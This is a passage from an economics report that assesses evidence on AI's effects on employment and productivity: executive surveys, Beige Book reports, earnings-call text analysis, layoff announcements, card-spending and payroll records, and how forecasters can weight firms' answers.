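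Remote work is the closest recent case of executives predicting a lasting change in how their own firms operate. In the spring of 2020, the SBU asked firms how much their staff would work from home after the pandemic. Firms expected the share of days worked from home to triple, from about 5% to about 16%. By 2023, the share was more than a quarter, according to monthly surveys of US workers run by Barrero, Bloom and Davis.

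The executives correctly predicted the direction of the change and that it would outlast the emergency, which many people doubted at the time, but they underestimated its size. The comparison is loose because employers made the forecast and workers reported the outcome, but differences in definitions are unlikely to explain a gap of ten points.

When firms forecast remote work, they also had advantages that they lack with AI. Video calls and shared documents were already mature, and firms had just tested them on much of their workforce for two months. Their forecasts were probably wrong partly because the decision wasn't entirely theirs. Workers turned out to like working from home, and in a tight labour market an employer that refused to allow it could lose them to one that did. AI's effect on jobs will also depend on customers, competitors and suppliers, and an executive can misjudge them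 even if she knows her own firm perfectly.

BTOS firms overestimated how quickly they would take up AI in 2023 and 2024 but underestimated it in 2026, so we can't conclude that executives underestimate structural change in general.

### Forecasts that keep moving

In early 2025, UK executives in the DMP expected AI to cut jobs by 0.8% over three years. By the following winter, they expected a cut of 1.4%. Forecasts that change by three-quarters in about nine months may be unreliable.

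Some of this movement may come from the question itself. It always covers the next three years, so the later forecast left out most of 2025, when little happened, and took in most of 2028. Suppose that UK executives had believed all along that AI would cut employment by nothing in 2025, by 0.2% in 2026, by 0.45% in 2027 and by 0.75% in 2028. Asked in March 2025, they would have included only a quarter of the cut for 2028:

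0 + 0.2 + 0.45 + ¼ × 0.75 = 0.84

Asked at the end of 2025, they would have included all of it:

0.2 + 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.4

These figures almost exactly match the DMP's, even though nobody in this example changed their mind. The real executives may have changed theirs. The survey could separate the two explanations by also asking about a fixed date, such as the end of 2028, in every round. With two rounds planned each year, the answers would soon show whether beliefs were changing.

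*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) describes an experiment in which German tax advisers learned how much of the work in their profession software could do. Advisers who did not regularly use AI changed their expectations about their firm's finances more than regular users did, but barely changed their expectations about employment. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, forecasts of productivity gains deserve less trust than forecasts of hiring, at least from firms that have barely started using AI.

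Some three-year forecasts already look doubtful. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms in the four countries used some AI technology and 75% expected to be using it within three years. In the UK, the rate had just risen ten points in less than a year. A rate near 70% has limited room to grow, and some firms will never need AI, but a rise of only six points by the end of 2028 would be a very sudden slowdown.

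These three-year forecasts are hard to make because the tools that firms will use in 2028 don't exist yet. An executive who answered in November 2025 could judge the tools available then but only guess at their successors. Her answer is better evidence of what the firm intended at the time than of where it will be in 2028. Those intentions can still affect hiring, since a manager who expects to need fewer clerks may stop replacing those who leave well before the software is ready.

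The forecasts fall due at very different times.

| Forecast | When firms made it | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS, own use of AI | Every two weeks | Six months later |
| CFO Survey, AI spending and AI's effects in 2026 | November 2025 to January 2026 | End of 2026 |
| DMP, effects over three years | February to April 2025 | February to April 2028 |
| SBU, DMP, German and Australian panels, effects over three years | November 2025 to January 2026 | November 2028 to January 2029 |

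The CFO Survey's forecasts of large increases in AI spending will be among the first to test, because finance chiefs can add up their 2026 invoices in January 2027. Of the firms in Baslandze and colleagues' sample, 59% invested in AI in 2025 and 85% expected to in 2026. In manufacturing and construction, 48% invested in 2025 and 81% expected to in 2026. The median firm spent $2,000 in 2025 and planned to spend $35,000 in 2026.

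Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs will be harder to check, because even in 2028 nobody will be able to observe the same firms without AI. The simplest check would compare an executive's forecast with her own later estimate, but both could be wrong in the same way. A stricter test would look at whether the SBU firms that predicted the largest job cuts then shrank relative to similar firms. The Atlanta Fed already collects each firm's headcount, so it could run a first version of this test at the end of 2026, a third of the way through the forecast period.

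## What interviews, earnings calls and layoff announcements add

Firms also describe AI in their own words in earnings calls, layoff announcements, survey comments and interviews with the regional Federal Reserve Banks. These accounts can include reasons and details that tick-box questions miss, but they are hard to combine into totals, and the speaker often has an audience to please.

### How text becomes a number

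The simplest method is to count how often a word appears. "Tariff" appeared 100 times in the August 2025 issue of the Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's regular summary of reports from businesses, and 64 times in the October issue, according to Kitco's *US economic activity little changed, employment stable in recent weeks, Fed says* (2025). Contacts in many parts of the country still reported cost increases from tariffs in October, so tariffs had not become a third less important to firms. A word count measures how much people talk about a subject, and they may talk about it less once it stops being new.

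Counts of AI phrases also become unreliable when the vocabulary changes. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that "generative AI" was the most common AI phrase in executives' talk about productivity in 2023. From 2025 executives used it less, while "using AI" and "AI tools" became more common. Counting only the older phrase would have wrongly suggested that firms were losing interest.

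To score tone, a program typically counts the positive and negative words on a fixed list and divides the difference by the length of the text. This works badly for sentences about savings. "AI cut errors and eliminated delays" is good news in six words, but a word list could easily class four of them as negative:

(0 − 4) ÷ 6 = −0.67

A language model can avoid this mistake because it reads the sentence as a whole. Researchers give the model each passage with a few fixed questions, such as whether the speaker is describing something that has happened or something expected, and tally the answers. The model's mistakes distort the results most when the researcher is looking for something rare. Suppose that 50 sentences in 1,000 describe gains already made and 950 describe hopes, and that the model labels 97% of each group correctly. It will find about 48 of the real gains but also label about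 28 of the hopes as gains, so more than a third of the sentences it labels as gains will be errors.

### The Beige Book

The Fed publishes the Beige Book eight times a year. Each of the 12 Reserve Banks gathers reports from its directors and questions businesses, community groups, economists and market experts, by interview or online. According to *The Beige Book* (2026), the Banks try to assemble a varied group of contacts who can give accurate information, rather than choosing them at random. One Bank then writes the national summary. The Chicago Fed wrote the July 2026 summary from information collected up to 6 July, and the Fed published it nine days later. This speed is most useful when official figures stop, and Treasury & Risk (2025) noted that anecdotal reports drew more attention during the 2025 government shutdown.

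Economists have tested whether the Beige Book's anecdotes contain useful information. For *How Well Does the Beige Book Reflect Economic Activity?* (2002), Balke and Petersen read old issues and gave each a numerical score. The scores helped to predict GDP growth in the current quarter and the next, and added information to professional forecasts for the current quarter. In *Measuring the Information Content of the Beige Book* (2009), Armesto and colleagues replaced human readers with software that scores optimistic and pessimistic language. They found that the text predicted GDP, national employment and, in most Districts, regional employment. In a 2024 study for the Cleveland Fed, Filippou and colleagues scored the tone of issues back to 1970. They found that differences in tone between Districts help to forecast recessions.

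These results concern the overall tone of a long document. They don't show how far to trust the one or two sentences about AI that usually appear in the national summary.

The Beige Book's passages on AI don't follow a steady trend. In April 2023 some firms were already using AI in place of professional hires, according to extracts in Sutherland's *A Beige Book Turning Point*. In the October 2025 issue, more employers reported reducing headcount, and some gave increased investment in AI as a reason (Saphir, Reuters, carried by Kitco). In the November 2025 issue, reproduced by Calculated Risk (2025), a few firms said that AI had replaced entry-level positions or had made existing workers productive enough that the firms held back hiring. More Districts reported firms limiting headcount through hiring freezes and attrition than through layoffs.

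Two months later, AI's effect on hiring was still limited, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Federal Reserve report finds a mild upswing in the economy*. Another issue of the Beige Book in early 2026 contained little evidence that AI was replacing workers, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL, *Fed report says economy solid, notes disruption from immigration crackdown in Minnesota*. In July the national summary described firms using AI to screen job applicants and make workers more productive. The only AI layoffs in the Boston Fed's report were of some white-collar staff at one services firm. By September, Districts were reporting both positive and negative effects on the demand for labour, according to the Federal Reserve's *Beige Book Report* (2026).

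In *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs*, Ehsan (2026) reported in October that AI was starting to cost jobs in five of the 12 Federal Reserve Districts. This count doesn't measure the share of the economy affected, because a District counts once whether one contact mentions AI or a hundred do. A different Reserve Bank may also write each national summary, so a change in wording from "limited" to "positive and negative" may partly reflect a change of author. Still, reports from five Districts are harder to dismiss than a report from one firm in Boston. In the November issue, employment rose slightly overall (trend.at's *Beige Book* (2026)), so other hiring more than offset any losses from AI.

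### Earnings calls

Most large listed companies hold a quarterly call in which executives present results and answer analysts' questions. Economists at the St. Louis Fed searched about 490,000 transcripts of these calls, from 5,198 US firms between 2000 and 2025. A program extracted every sentence with a word such as "efficiency", along with the sentences on either side. A small language model, Qwen3-3B, then recorded whether each passage involved AI, whether productivity was rising, falling or unchanged, and whether the speaker meant the past, the present or the future. The economists dropped sentences unrelated to the firm's productivity, such as a remark about a "productive meeting", which left 910,955 sentences.

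The share of executives' sentences about productivity on earnings calls that mentioned AI rose from 1.5% in the last quarter of 2022 to 15.6% in the last quarter of 2025, according to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*. About 95% of the sentences that mentioned AI referred to future gains, compared with 74% of the other productivity sentences. Executives described productivity as rising in 95% of the sentences that mentioned AI and 75% of the others.

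The volume of talk about gains already made is tiny. The dataset has about 1.9 productivity sentences per call. If 15.6% of those are about AI and 5% of the AI ones concern the past or present, then:

1.9 × 0.156 × 0.05 = 0.015

That is about one sentence per 70 calls, and some of those sentences are probably labelling errors of the kind described above. Firms talked about productivity more than usual in 2025, so the true rate for that year may be a little higher.

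The use of the future tense is the most informative result, because it should change first. If firms were starting to see gains, the 95% share should fall, but the pattern was the same in 2023 and 2025. The San Francisco Fed's estimate of TFP growth, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment, was also only 0.07% over the year to the first quarter of 2026. US securities law complicates this reading a little. It gives companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that they label as forecasts, so executives have a reason to put a doubtful gain in the future tense. But the same protection covers all other productivity talk, which is much less often about the future.

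The optimism on earnings calls deserves less trust. Executives want investors to think well of the company, and some of them sell AI products. They have little reason to announce that AI has made no difference, so counting sentences about AI tends to miss companies where it hasn't. When the Atlanta Fed asked executives privately in the SBU, 91% of those in the US reported no effect on productivity over three years.

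Aakash Kalyani, one of the St. Louis economists, told Lichtenberg (*Fed study*, 2026), "We trust what people do, not what they say." Firms that speak well of AI have raised their investment and research spending, a link the team did not find when it first looked in 2024. But the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) found that all the growth in listed firms' capital and research spending came from the largest companies that were positive about AI. Their spending shows that those companies believe what they say, but not whether an ordinary firm that buys their services gains anything. Most ordinary firms are not listed and hold no earnings calls.

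### What finance chiefs write in a blank space

The CFO Survey asked executives to describe, in their own words, which roles and responsibilities AI would replace and which it would enhance. Half wrote that AI would replace none, 6% were unsure, and 44% described some replacement. That last share is large given that the average reported effect of AI on employment in 2025 was close to zero in the same survey, but a firm can automate a task without cutting the job of the person who did it.

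Four research assistants sorted the replies into BLS's 23 major occupational groups, and Baslandze and colleagues checked the results. One reply to the question about enhanced work read "Accounting, Finance; Fraud Group; Customer Experience, Call Center". The researchers coded it as one "enhanced" mention each for business and financial operations, legal, and office and administrative support. If the same executive had also written "data entry" under replaced roles, office support would have counted as replaced instead, because the researchers count an occupation as replaced when a firm names it as both enhanced and replaced.

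They then divide the number of firms that describe an occupation as replaced by the number that describe it as enhanced. If 81 firms put office support in the first group and 40 in the second, the index is:

81 ÷ 40 = 2.025

That is the published value for office support, but the counts here are only illustrative. The table gives the published index for occupations with at least 20 mentions.

| Occupation | Replaced mentions per enhanced mention |
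|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 2.025 |
| Business and financial | 0.829 |
| Computer and information technology | 0.596 |
| Legal | 0.471 |
| Production | 0.308 |
| Sales | 0.298 |
| Management | 0.138 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.100 |

The order is plausible, but the exact values depend on the coding. If 20 of the 81 firms in the example had named office support in both places, counting them as enhanced would give 61 ÷ 60, or about 1.0, and clerks would no longer look especially threatened. Placing a "fraud group" under legal work is also a judgement call, since many fraud teams consist of analysts or call handlers. A few such decisions could shift the legal figure noticeably if it rests on few mentions.

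*How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), an earlier summary, presented the same kind of replies as word clouds, with more frequent words shown larger. In the May version of the study, marketing and accounting appear in the clouds for both replaced and enhanced work. A word cloud can't show whether one firm expects AI to do both or firms disagree, which is one reason to code replies firm by firm.

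Baslandze and colleagues also found that each additional occupation a firm described as replaced was associated with 0.43 percentage points less expected employment growth from AI in 2026. They interpret this as agreement with realised changes in employment, but the figure measures expected changes, and the same executive gave both answers on the same form. The result therefore shows that executives' answers are consistent with each other. Like a diffusion index, the ratio of replaced to enhanced mentions ignores the size of each change.

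### Counting announced layoffs

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago company that employers hire to help dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts that US employers announce. It sorts the cuts by stated reason and has recorded AI as a reason since 2023. The table combines figures from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for May.

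| Period | Cuts that cite AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

AI's share of announced job cuts quadrupled partly because total cuts fell. Government had announced 284,827 cuts by May 2025, most of them in the federal workforce. But leaving government out raises the 2025 share to only about 6%, so most of the rise came from employers citing AI far more often.

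The monthly figures are too erratic to track AI's effect on work. The 2025 total was 54,836, which leaves 142 for December, and the figure for May 2026 was 38,579. A few large employers cause such swings. In November 2026 Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, with AI among its reasons. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company is based, rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier, so this plan probably explains much of the month's jump. CME Group (2026) warns that the count does not separate cuts planned for next month from cuts planned for later years.

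The Challenger total for the year is less than 0.1% of the US workforce of about 160 million. It is also well below the 501,836 jobs that executives in the CFO Survey expected AI to remove in 2026, which makes sense if about two-thirds of the reduction comes from lower hiring rather than layoffs, as UK executives in the DMP expected. The remaining third is about 167,000, close to the Challenger total, but the match may be a coincidence because the CFO Survey figure is a net forecast for all firms, while the Challenger figure mostly covers announcements by big ones.

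Official payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The payroll figure and November's layoff announcements don't help to interpret each other, because payrolls record hires minus departures, while many of the workers covered by the announcements are still employed.

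### Too much blame on AI, or too little

Challenger records what employers say but cannot verify it. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is modernising. The headline of Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) includes the claim that "the labor data isn't buying it", and the low rates of AI layoffs that firms report in surveys also give reason to doubt the announcements. These comparisons don't prove that any particular announcement is false, since a hundred thousand real AI layoffs spread over a year would barely show up in national data.

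Other firms have reasons not to attribute layoffs to AI, since doing so can anger staff, customers and politicians and invite questions about whether the software really does the work. The closest thing to a test of this is New York State's layoff notice form. Federal law requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs, but not to say whether AI was a reason. Since March 2025, New York's form has included a question about whether technological innovation or automation is a reason for the layoffs and, if so, which technology. Press reports during the question's first year found no employer that had ticked the box. Over roughly the same period, Challenger counted tens of thousands of job cuts attributed to AI across the country.

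Some of that contrast arises because executives can mention AI to investors as one theme among several, but have to be ready to defend an answer on a legal filing with the state. A company can also cut staff "because of AI" either because software now does their work or because it needs the money to pay for data centres. The Beige Book contacts who blamed "increased investment" in AI in October 2025 could have meant either. A company cutting staff to fund data centres could cite AI to shareholders and truthfully leave the box on New York's form empty.

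Large companies' public announcements probably tend to overstate AI's role, because investors are listening. AI's effect on hiring is probably understated, because firms rarely announce hiring cuts. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would partly address these problems by requiring large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter on AI layoffs and positions left unfilled because of AI. Firms would still have to judge for themselves whether AI was the cause, and would have legal reasons to be cautious.

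### Where words beat tick boxes

Firms' own words are most useful for finding things that nobody had thought to ask about. The Beige Book's contacts described using AI in place of professional hires five months before BTOS first asked about AI. In July 2026 they mentioned AI that screens job applicants, which could change who gets hired without changing a firm's headcount, so a question about total employment would not detect the effect. Firms' descriptions can also distinguish between actions that a survey combines in one answer, such as dismissing a clerk, freezing entry-level hiring, or cutting staff to pay for equipment.

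Interviews, earnings calls and layoff announcements are much worse than surveys at measuring how common an effect is. "A few firms" might mean four or forty, and the speakers in every source here volunteered, were chosen for their usefulness, or had a share price to support. Researchers can use a tick-box survey of a random sample to estimate, with a known margin of sampling error, that 2% of firms using AI cut jobs, even if the question is crude.

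If an open question reveals a new mechanism, such as cutting staff to fund AI, survey designers can add it as an answer on the next form and count how many firms choose it. Until recently, few survey teams could afford to ask many open questions, because people had to read the replies. A language model could now sort the 20,000 replies in a BTOS round cheaply, and research assistants would need to check only a sample.

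## What spending, usage and payroll records show

Records of card payments and payroll are useful because firms don't create them to impress investors, as they may with earnings calls and layoff announcements. They are also available about as quickly as survey results. But each dataset covers only the customers of the company that keeps it, and none of them shows why a firm spent more or hired less.

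### Who pays for AI, and how much

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of Ramp's client businesses paid for an AI product in October 2026. In Kent Applied's series of BTOS results, 24.6% of US businesses used AI in the two weeks to 4 October. Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 businesses (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*), but its size does not prevent bias if those businesses are unusual.

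The AI adoption rate measured from a card company's records depends heavily on which industries its clients are in. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, apply a stricter rule to Ramp's data, counting a firm only if it spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. By December 2025, 54% of clients in the information sector had met that test, compared with 14% in health care and 12% in hotels and restaurants.

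The trend in AI adoption looks more reliable than the level, because Ramp's data and the government's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) differ widely on the level but show similar growth. For March 2026, Ramp compared its own adoption rate of 50.4% with the government's 18.9%. By October, Ramp's rate had risen by 6.4 percentage points and the BTOS rate by 5.7, although Ramp changed its method in June, which may have slightly affected its figure.

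Ramp shifted its attention to spending per employee because the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%", according to *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*. At October's pace of one percentage point a month, the share would not reach 100% until 2030. Spending still separates heavy users from light ones, which an adoption rate can't do. In October the median firm spent $16.32 per employee, and the median among the top 1% of spenders was about $10,200. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic.

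The median firm's spending in Ramp's index, $196 per employee over a year, is also a rough check on survey answers. Finance chiefs in the CFO Survey planned median spending of $258 per employee at large firms and $357 at small ones for 2026. They counted things like staff training that Ramp's index leaves out, so their answers look about right.

Dollars are a poor guide to how much firms use AI when prices are falling. AI companies bill many business customers by the token, a fragment of a word. In a single month the average price of a token fell by 21%, while spending on tokens rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. Use must therefore have grown by more than a quarter:

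1.02 ÷ 0.79 = 1.29

Payment records, like GDP figures, are revised. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that monthly spending per employee among the top 1% fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205. But late transactions had just raised the July figure from about $7,400 to $7,976. The fall from the original July figure would have been under 3%, and late transactions for August could also shrink the reported fall.

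The most useful early signal in these records may be which departments are spending on AI. Customer support teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, while engineers accounted for 72%. If AI starts to replace call-centre work, these shares could change before survey answers about total employment do.

The payment company Stripe tracks weekly payments to nearly 20,000 businesses whose products depend on AI (Tedeschi, 2026, *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*). Their revenue grew at an annual rate of about 80% over the 13 weeks to 8 November, down from 140% a few months earlier. The index covers sellers of AI products and can't show which firms or households are buying them.

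### Three cents or thirty

Tracking the same firm's bills over several years can show what AI spending replaces. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens sorted firms that paid freelance marketplaces in both of the first two quarters of 2022 into four groups by the share of their spending that went there. He then compared how the groups' spending changed up to the third quarter of 2025, adjusting for each firm's usual spending and for changes common to all firms in each quarter.

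Across the sample, marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14%, and the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from nothing to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that paid a marketplace in spring 2022 paid none three years later. Compared with the firms that had relied on freelancers least, the heaviest users cut the marketplaces' share by 15 points more and raised AI's share by 0.8 points more. Dividing one by the other gives the AI spending that went with each dollar no longer paid to freelancers:

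0.8 ÷ 15 = 0.05

Stevens estimates three cents, though the 20- to 25-fold saving he derives from that figure implies four or five. The estimate for the next group down is 30 cents. He thinks the true figure lies between the two groups' estimates, which differ by a factor of ten.

The way Stevens chose the heaviest users may also exaggerate the effect. A firm in the middle of a big design project in spring 2022 would land in the top group, and its freelance spending would have dropped afterwards even without AI. Consistent with this, Stevens reports that the top group spent significantly more on freelancers in late 2021 than in early 2022, though he points out that the later drop was much larger and lasted. His figures also leave out the cost of any engineers the firms hired to run their AI tools, so the saving is probably smaller than it looks.

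### What AI companies see of their customers' work

AI companies can see what work people use their models for, which invoices and checkbox survey answers don't show. Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with its model Claude to a US government catalogue of work tasks, and records whether people hand a task over to the AI or work on it together. Anthropic has published new releases every three to six months since March 2025. Kharazian and colleagues cite a study by Massenkoff and McCrory that used these data and found meaningful use in only 33% of computer and mathematical tasks, although AI could in theory do 94% of them. Exposure scores based on what AI could do are therefore far higher than actual use.

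These reports give shares of conversations, not numbers of workers or firms, so they are of little use for measuring totals. If coding makes up 400 of 1,000 conversations one year and 600 of 2,000 the next, its share falls from 40% to 30% even though the number of coding conversations grows by half. Customers also move between AI companies, which can change the mix of work on Claude even if nobody's job has changed. OpenAI's adoption among Ramp's clients has levelled off, according to the FRED Blog, while Anthropic's rose so fast in early 2026 that it became the provider most of them pay.

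The coverage of Anthropic's index has also changed, from only its consumer apps in the first release to include, in later ones, use through the programming interface that businesses build into their own software (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). This created a break in the series, much as rewording the BTOS question did. Anthropic also decides what to publish about its own product.

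Token use bears on whether AI is replacing people. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens and Kharazian, 2026) finds that businesses use tokens steadily through the working week and far less at weekends, the same pattern as their card spending. If agents were working around the clock without direction, use would be spread more evenly and the weekend share would be rising. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because an agent that answers customers is busiest when customers write, and many write on weekdays.

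### Young workers on ADP's payrolls

The payroll company ADP serves firms that employ more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues track the ADP clients that have records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They match job titles to occupations, then sort the occupations into fifths by AI exposure.

Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by 4%. Only the young fared very differently. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three:

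0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than losing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where Claude's users tend to hand tasks over to it.

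The widely quoted figure of 16% comes from an earlier version and measures something else. It compared workers within the same firm and month, so a hiring freeze across a whole firm did not count as an effect of AI. By the simpler measure that the researchers now prefer, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has since widened by four points. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision, reports that the within-firm estimates still point the same way but have become more sensitive to technical choices. The new headline figure is easier to understand, but it can count firm-wide hiring freezes as an effect of AI.

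The sample has few firms with fewer than ten employees and none that opened after January 2021. It overrepresents manufacturers and jobs exposed to AI. About 30% of the job titles were missing, though the researchers could fill in some from the same person's other months. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* now updates the main results every month.

### What the critics say

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than causal, and they list several of the objections themselves. The gap shrinks when they control for education. That could mean graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or that AI does the kind of work new graduates used to do, and the two can't be told apart with these data.

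Timing is another problem. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the decline began before ChatGPT's release, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some of the divergence began earlier. They reply that exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and then fell below it.

Higher interest rates may also have held back hiring in the same occupations. The gap kept widening long after rates peaked, which counts against this explanation, but *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that its measure of sensitivity to interest rates is too weak to rule it out. It finds a relative decline among young workers in exposed jobs but notes that this doesn't amount to a general loss of jobs for the young. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative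 AI Rule Out?*, report that similar relative declines followed the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. Young people in these occupations may simply be affected most whenever firms hire less.

The best support from outside ADP comes from government records. Meng and Chen report that Tucker, at the Census Bureau, found a 12.4% decline for workers aged 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. That would leave a decline of at least 9%, which is smaller than the ADP gap but hard to dismiss. Carollo and colleagues also see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and think most of the transition is still ahead.

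Most studies that compare AI-exposed occupations with others have found no clear fall in employment overall. Meng and Chen examine how large a fall these studies could have missed. US workers spend about 4% to 6% of their hours using generative AI and say it saves them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, or roughly 36 hours for every 100 spent using it. If employers used all of that saved time to cut staff, employment in an occupation would fall by about 0.36% for each 1% of its hours done with AI. Meng and Chen reran two of the studies and found that the data could not rule out falls of up to 0.39% in one and 0.45% in the other.

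So those results are compatible both with no job losses and with employers cutting jobs to match all the hours AI saves. The calculation assumes that hours of AI use rise in proportion to an occupation's exposure, which nobody has verified. Even so, finding "no clear effect" offers little reassurance when AI accounts for a twentieth of working time.

### Can the payrolls and the executives both be right?

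The great majority of executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues, and of AI users in BTOS, reported no effect on their firm's employment. Much of the apparent conflict with the payroll records disappears at the level of a single firm. Take an employer with 200 staff, ten of them under 26 and in exposed jobs. A gap of 19% is about two people. It took 43 months to open, so over the six months that BTOS asks about, it comes to a quarter of one job:

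10 × 0.19 × 6 ÷ 43 = 0.27

No manager would notice that, let alone report it as a fall in total employment. The firm also didn't dismiss anyone. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, human resources executives say AI's effects appear mainly in merged roles and in hires that firms don't make.

The three-year answers are harder to reconcile. Suppose that 3% of US workers are aged 22 to 25 and in the more exposed occupations. If AI had caused the whole gap, total employment would be lower by:

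3% × 19% = 0.57%

US executives in the SBU put AI's effect over the past three years at −0.09%, about a sixth of that. They may be missing most of the effect because nobody records the graduates a firm didn't recruit. Firms may have hired experienced people instead, which would leave their headcount unchanged. Some of the young people may have taken less exposed jobs, where employment grew. AI may instead have caused only a small part of the gap, in which case the executives are about right.

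Payroll records alone can't show which of these explanations is right, because two insurers with identical clerical staff get the same exposure score even if only one has bought the software.

### Linking AI use to staff records

Researchers can get around this problem by linking evidence of a firm's AI use to its staff records. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study linked survey answers about chatbots to administrative records and found almost no effect as of 2024. Their 2026 paper, as Meng and Chen describe it, reports a decline in early-career employment, but the decline is not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI, where it should be largest if chatbots were the cause. This is the strongest evidence against attributing the American payroll gap to AI, though firms might also cut junior hiring because of what they expect AI to do later, whether or not they use it now.

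In the US, Kharazian and colleagues linked Ramp's payment data to staff numbers that the company Revelio Labs compiles from public online profiles. Of 21,559 firms, 5,633 became steady buyers of AI. The researchers compared each buyer with firms that spent similarly on AI but started later, because firms that never bought AI had been growing more slowly all along.

| | Light buyers | Heavy buyers |
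|---|---|---|
| Firms | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average staff before buying AI | 193 | 27 |
| AI spending per employee, monthly | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Change in staff over two years | −0.6% (not significant) | +10.2% |
| Change in entry-level staff | −1.7% (not significant) | +12.0% |

The result for light buyers agrees with what most firms tell surveys. The growth at heavy buyers deserves more doubt, because a start-up that has just raised money will hire people and buy AI in the same months. Venture capital backed 34% of the buyers, compared with 10% of the other firms. Heavy buyers' staff numbers also differed significantly from the comparison group's in three of the 11 months tested before they bought AI.

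The definition of "heavy" adds to the problem, because it divides AI spending in the first three months by the number of staff beforehand. A firm that hires quickly in those months needs more subscriptions and is more likely to count as heavy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note more generally that firms choose when to adopt AI, so differences between adopters and other firms can reflect the reasons for that choice.

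Links of this kind also take time, as the dates of some recent releases show.

| Record | Latest period covered | Published | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to AI sellers | Week to 8 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 11 days | Tedeschi |
| Firms' payments for AI | October 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 11 days | Kharazian |
| BTOS answers | Fortnight to 4 October 2026 | 22 October 2026 | 18 days | Willison |
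| ADP payrolls by age and exposure | June 2026 | 12 August 2026 | Six weeks | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
| Payments linked to staff profiles | February 2026 | 30 June 2026 | Four months | Kharazian and colleagues |
| Government employment records by age | Second quarter of 2025 | 2026 | At least six months | Meng and Chen |

Goldschlag proposes linking firms' survey answers to government records of their staff. The linked data would cover ordinary firms, not only a card company's clients, but they would be available only once the slowest records arrived. If the Census Bureau linked BTOS answers from November 2026 to data that arrive as slowly as Tucker's, economists could not see what those firms did over the following six months until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

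## How a forecaster can use firms' answers

Executives in the four-country surveys expected AI to lower employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years. A forecaster would usually start with an estimate made without the surveys and move it part of the way towards the executives' figure. This uses the information in their answers without treating the figure as exact.

### How far to move

Nowcasting models do the same whenever a new figure arrives. In the simplest version, the forecaster needs the prior estimate, the survey's reading and the typical error of each:

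weight = (prior's error)² ÷ [(prior's error)² + (survey's error)²]

new estimate = prior + weight × (survey − prior)

Statisticians call this precision weighting. Precision is 1 divided by the squared error, and each source counts in proportion to its precision.

Suppose a forecaster has read the Danish study and the US comparisons between occupations, but no surveys. She expects AI to cut employment at existing firms by 0.2% over three years, with a typical error of 0.5 percentage points. The larger she thinks the survey's error could be, the less it should change her forecast.

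If chance were the only source of error, the survey would be very accurate. The answers that Yotzov and colleagues collected from nearly 6,000 executives have a spread of about 2.6 points, so chance should move the average by only about 0.03. Large firms count for more, which raises that figure, so a cautious forecaster might use 0.1:

0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 0.1²) = 0.96

−0.2 + 0.96 × (−0.7 + 0.2) = −0.68

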